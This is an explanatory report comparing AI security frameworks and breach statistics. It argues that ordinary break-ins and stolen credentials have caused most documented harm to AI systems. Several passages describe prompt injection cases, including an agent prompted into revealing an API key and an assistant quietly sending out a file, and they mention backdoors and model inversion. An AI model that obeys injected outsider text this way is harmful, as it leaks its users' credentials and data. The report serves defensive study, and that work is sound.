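STRIDE is the easiest starting point for a company planning a new AI system, because designers can apply it with a diagram and no knowledge of machine learning. It doesn't list the attacks on models that researchers have demonstrated, so a team that trains its own models also needs NIST's taxonomy, which matches attacks with defences and explains the defences' limits. A company that rents its model can skip most of the taxonomy's material on training.

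Developers building on a rented model will probably get more from OWASP's lists, which are short and cover mistakes they can fix. The list for agents is the better choice once the application can spend money, send messages or change files. With only ten entries each, the lists are incomplete, and the shop would not have learned from either one to protect its developer's key.

Testers and monitoring teams need the detail in ATLAS and ATT&CK. Testers can try a sequence of techniques, and monitoring teams can check whether they would notice each one. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks that help defenders rehearse attacks on AI, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. ATLAS and ATT&CK work best together, because an intruder who gets in through an ordinary phishing email may then alter a model's documents.

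VERIS is best suited to counting incidents, since it records actions in a fixed vocabulary and lets one incident include several of them. Investigators who use it for attacks on agents should write down how they classified the deceived agent, so that others can regroup the figures. The Cyber AI Profile is meant for managers who decide what the whole organisation should spend on AI security, but it is a preliminary draft and may change. Developers of high-risk systems for the European market must comply with Article 15. They should check their designs against the attacks it names and also against phishing and prompt injection, which it doesn't name.

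## Which threats have done the most harm to AI systems so far?

Ordinary break-ins and stolen credentials have done most of the documented harm to AI systems. Attacks on the models themselves may have done more harm than is known, because few organisations would notice them and no public count clearly separates them from other attacks. General breach statistics can't settle the question because they differ on whether phishing or software flaws let in more intruders, and none isolates AI systems.

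### What the general breach reports count

Phishing was the most common way for attackers to get in during the first quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026). It accounted for more than a third of the cases where investigators at Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, could determine the point of entry. Phishing had lost first place for months after attackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, a document-sharing product, in 2025. At the peak, 62 percent of Talos' cases involved attacks on software exposed to the internet. That share fell to 18 percent after companies installed emergency patches and detection improved.

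Verizon collects data on incidents from police forces, incident-response firms and national computer emergency teams. Its 2026 report covers November 2024 to October 2025 and, for the first time in 19 years, ranks software flaws above stolen credentials as the most common way in, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Security Point Break (2026) puts flaws at 31 percent of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier, and credentials at 13 percent. Some of the fall in the credentials figure came from Verizon starting to count pretexting separately, and not necessarily from any change in what attackers did.

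ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, attributes 60.4 percent of unauthorised access to software flaws, but this share covers only incidents where it identified the method of entry. According to Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026), those were just 5.2 percent of unauthorised-access incidents. The agency analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025, mostly from open sources, and 39.5 percent of them involved unauthorised access. That makes about 3,260 intrusions, of which about 170 had a known method and about 100 began with a software flaw. ENISA also reports that phishing made up 77.8 percent of social-engineering techniques, but this can't be compared with the 60.4 percent because the two figures are shares of different groups.

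A year earlier, ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* had ranked phishing first at about 60 percent and software flaws second at 21.3 percent. That edition covered July 2024 to June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* (2025), so the two periods overlap by six months. Attackers are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in so short a time, so the reversal probably has more to do with which incidents had a known method of entry.

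Phishing ranked first for the fourth year running in IBM's yearly survey of organisations that have suffered a data breach (Underhill, 2026, *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*).

| Source | Period | Sample | Most common known way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | January to March 2026 | Cases its own investigators handled | Phishing |
| Verizon | November 2024 to October 2025 | More than 22,000 breaches reported by many organisations | Software flaws |
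| ENISA | 2025 | 8,257 incidents in the EU, mostly from open sources | Software flaws |
| IBM (2026) | March 2025 to February 2026 | 602 organisations that had a breach | Phishing |

None of these rankings shows whether the intruder was targeting an AI system. A stolen key to a model provider counts the same as any other stolen credential. All four samples also end before the series of break-ins at AI hosting platforms in October 2026.

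### Breaches of AI models and applications

IBM's survey, which the research firm Ponemon Institute carries out, asks about AI systems separately. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* reports that Ponemon interviewed more than 3,500 security and business leaders. In the 2026 edition, 21 percent of the organisations reported an incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13 percent a year earlier, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). That is about 126 of the 602 organisations.

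Every organisation in the survey had suffered a data breach, so the share of all companies whose AI systems attackers have breached must be lower than 21 percent. The survey also covered only breaches in which between 2,590 and 115,380 records were lost, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), so it probably excludes thefts that only ran up a company's bill for AI usage.

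The two most common causes, at 27 percent each, were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and wrongly configured cloud services. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of the breaches came from weaknesses around the model and not from flaws in it. Consistent with this, companies that ran open-source models and companies that bought AI from a vendor had similar rates of incidents. But the two leading causes together explain at most 54 percent of the breaches, and the rest may include stolen passwords, attacks on models or both. The sample was also small, at 126 organisations, and it was not random. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure for either cause could be anywhere between about 19 and 35 percent.

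The survey's figures on access controls also support the view that ordinary precautions matter most. As a rough comparison, 92 percent of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls on their AI systems, while 60 percent of all organisations surveyed did not report using such controls.

| | Organisations | Reported an AI breach | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI access controls | about 241 | about 10 | 4% |
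| Without them | about 361 | about 116 | 32% |

Controls may not explain all of this difference. A manager whose AI system has just leaked customer records will probably say its controls were not proper, even if she would have called them adequate a month earlier. The two questions may also have used different standards. Still, an eightfold gap is large, and access controls would look worthwhile unless these explanations accounted for most of it.

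The survey also contains the strongest evidence that attacks on models do real damage. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, cost victims an average of $6.07 million per breach, and prompt injection cost $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The averages for these two attacks come from an unstated part of a group of about 126. They don't show which threat has done the most harm overall, because that also depends on how often each attack happens.

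It is also unclear how the victims identified the attacks. Someone who extracts training data by querying a model leaves a record of the queries, but most of them look like ordinary use. A company might call its breach model inversion because investigators had proof, or because someone could not think of another explanation for the leak.

Two other figures from the same survey are easy to mistake for the 21 percent, but neither measures attacks on AI systems. IBM says that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 43 percent of incidents involved shadow AI, or AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval.

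The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, does not fill the gap either. It relies largely on press coverage, so it misses breaches that companies keep quiet, and it includes accidents and deepfake frauds as well as attacks.

### Why the shares can add up to 200 percent

Even a complete list of attacks would give different rankings depending on how investigators counted. Suppose they record these five invented incidents.

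| Incident | Phishing | Hacking | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake email gets a developer's key, and the thief uses it to alter an assistant's documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fake login page gets an engineer's password, and the thief logs in and runs up a bill for AI usage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A contractor, under his own name, talks an employee into lending him a password and copies training data | Yes | Yes | No |
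| An intruder exploits an unpatched flaw in an AI gateway | No | Yes | No |
| A stranger publishes a malicious tool under a well-known company's name | No | No | Yes |
| **Share of the five incidents** | **60%** | **80%** | **60%** |

The shares add up to 200 percent because the five incidents received ten labels. Each share is correct, but it would be a mistake to put them in a pie chart or to say that hacking causes 80 percent of the harm and everything else causes the other 20 percent.

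If the investigators count only the first step of each incident, phishing accounts for 60 percent of the incidents, hacking 20 percent and spoofing 20 percent. This change in counting alone moves hacking from first place to joint last. A company deciding which precaution to buy first may prefer to count first steps, since stopping the phishing would have stopped three of the five incidents. But if it wants to limit the damage when an intruder gets in anyway, it needs to count every step.

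### Feasible, demonstrated and realized

MITRE's ATLAS gives each technique a maturity label instead of counting incidents. Roughly, "feasible" means researchers have shown that the technique can work, "demonstrated" means somebody has carried it out against a realistic system, and "realized" means real attackers have used it.

The labels reflect what people have documented, which can differ a lot from what attackers do. In the July 2026 data, gathering a victim's publicly available models and datasets is labeled "realized", searching for its researchers' unreviewed papers is "demonstrated", and reading its technical blog is only "feasible". Spies have almost certainly read AI companies' blogs, since that is free and legal, so "feasible" here can only mean that nobody has written up an example. A technique that criminals used once and one that they use every day can also both be labeled "realized".

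Public evidence is enough to call phishing, impersonation and masquerading realized, by the plain meaning of the labels. Criminals sent users fake notices about suspended Claude features, a Chinese group posed as an Anthropic employee, and a stranger's package passed for Postmark's email tool. The evidence on prompt injection is more mixed. Researchers found EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, and neither has a known victim. But the intruder who reached METR's server got the key by prompting an agent to reveal it, and some companies in IBM's survey blamed prompt injection for their losses. Real attackers have used prompt injection, but how often is unknown.

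### Do ordinary break-ins really dominate?

The case that ordinary break-ins have done the most harm rests mainly on measured losses. The thefts from METR and from Railway's customers together led to about $1.3 million in stolen AI usage, and analysts estimate that the March attack on LiteLLM exposed credentials from thousands of organisations. An attacker could have done much the same to a company with no AI, except that there would have been no AI usage to steal. Verizon's figures on breaches in general also support this case. Breaches involving a third party rose by 60 percent in a year to nearly half of the total, and many of the known break-ins at AI companies also involved suppliers.

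Anthropic alleges that operators linked to Alibaba carried out a large attack on a model itself by copying Claude's abilities. If Anthropic is right about the scale, this may be the most costly attack on an AI system so far, but breach surveys leave it out because nobody lost any records.

Attacks on models may be undercounted because investigators have limited evidence. Talos found insufficient logging in 18 percent of its cases, which limited what its investigators could reconstruct. In IBM's 2025 survey, 8 percent of organisations did not know whether attackers had compromised their AI models or applications, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* (2025). Investigators may also classify an attack on a model as something else. For example, they would normally record METR's loss as a failed login check and a stolen key, although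 a model also followed a stranger's instructions.

But poor logging also hides ordinary break-ins, so it changes the ranking only if investigators miss attacks on models much more often. Suppose they know of 90 ordinary break-ins to AI systems and 10 attacks on models, and they detect half of all ordinary break-ins. The true number of ordinary break-ins would then be 180, and attacks on models would be equally common only if investigators missed 17 out of every 18.

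Undercounting is quite possible for attacks that only take information or wait. Nobody sees a backdoor until someone types the trigger, and an employee whose assistant has quietly sent out a file may never have a reason to look. Undercounting is much less likely for attacks that move money or delete files, because the victim notices the loss. If criminals were regularly using prompt injection to steal money, more victims should be looking for it by now. The possibility of undercounting is therefore a good reason to worry about leaks and poisoned data, but a weak reason to think that attacks on models have already caused greater financial losses than stolen keys.

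Companies could reduce the uncertainty by measuring how many attacks they miss. A company could plant harmless injected instructions in its own documents and emails and count how many its staff or software detect. If they caught two out of 20, ten real detections in a year would suggest about 100 attacks. The estimate would be crude, since real attackers may hide their instructions better than the testers do. The test also requires the company to log what its agents read, where each text came from and which tools they then used. Investigators need the same records after a real incident.

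Incident reports would be more useful if they recorded every step of an attack and whether a model followed an outsider's text. IBM could also publish how many organisations each of its averages covers, so readers could tell whether the $5.89 million for prompt injection comes from four companies or 40. Amazon, Google and OpenAI already have much of the data on stolen keys, because customers complain to them when their bills jump overnight. They could publish how many such claims they get each year and how much the disputed usage was worth.
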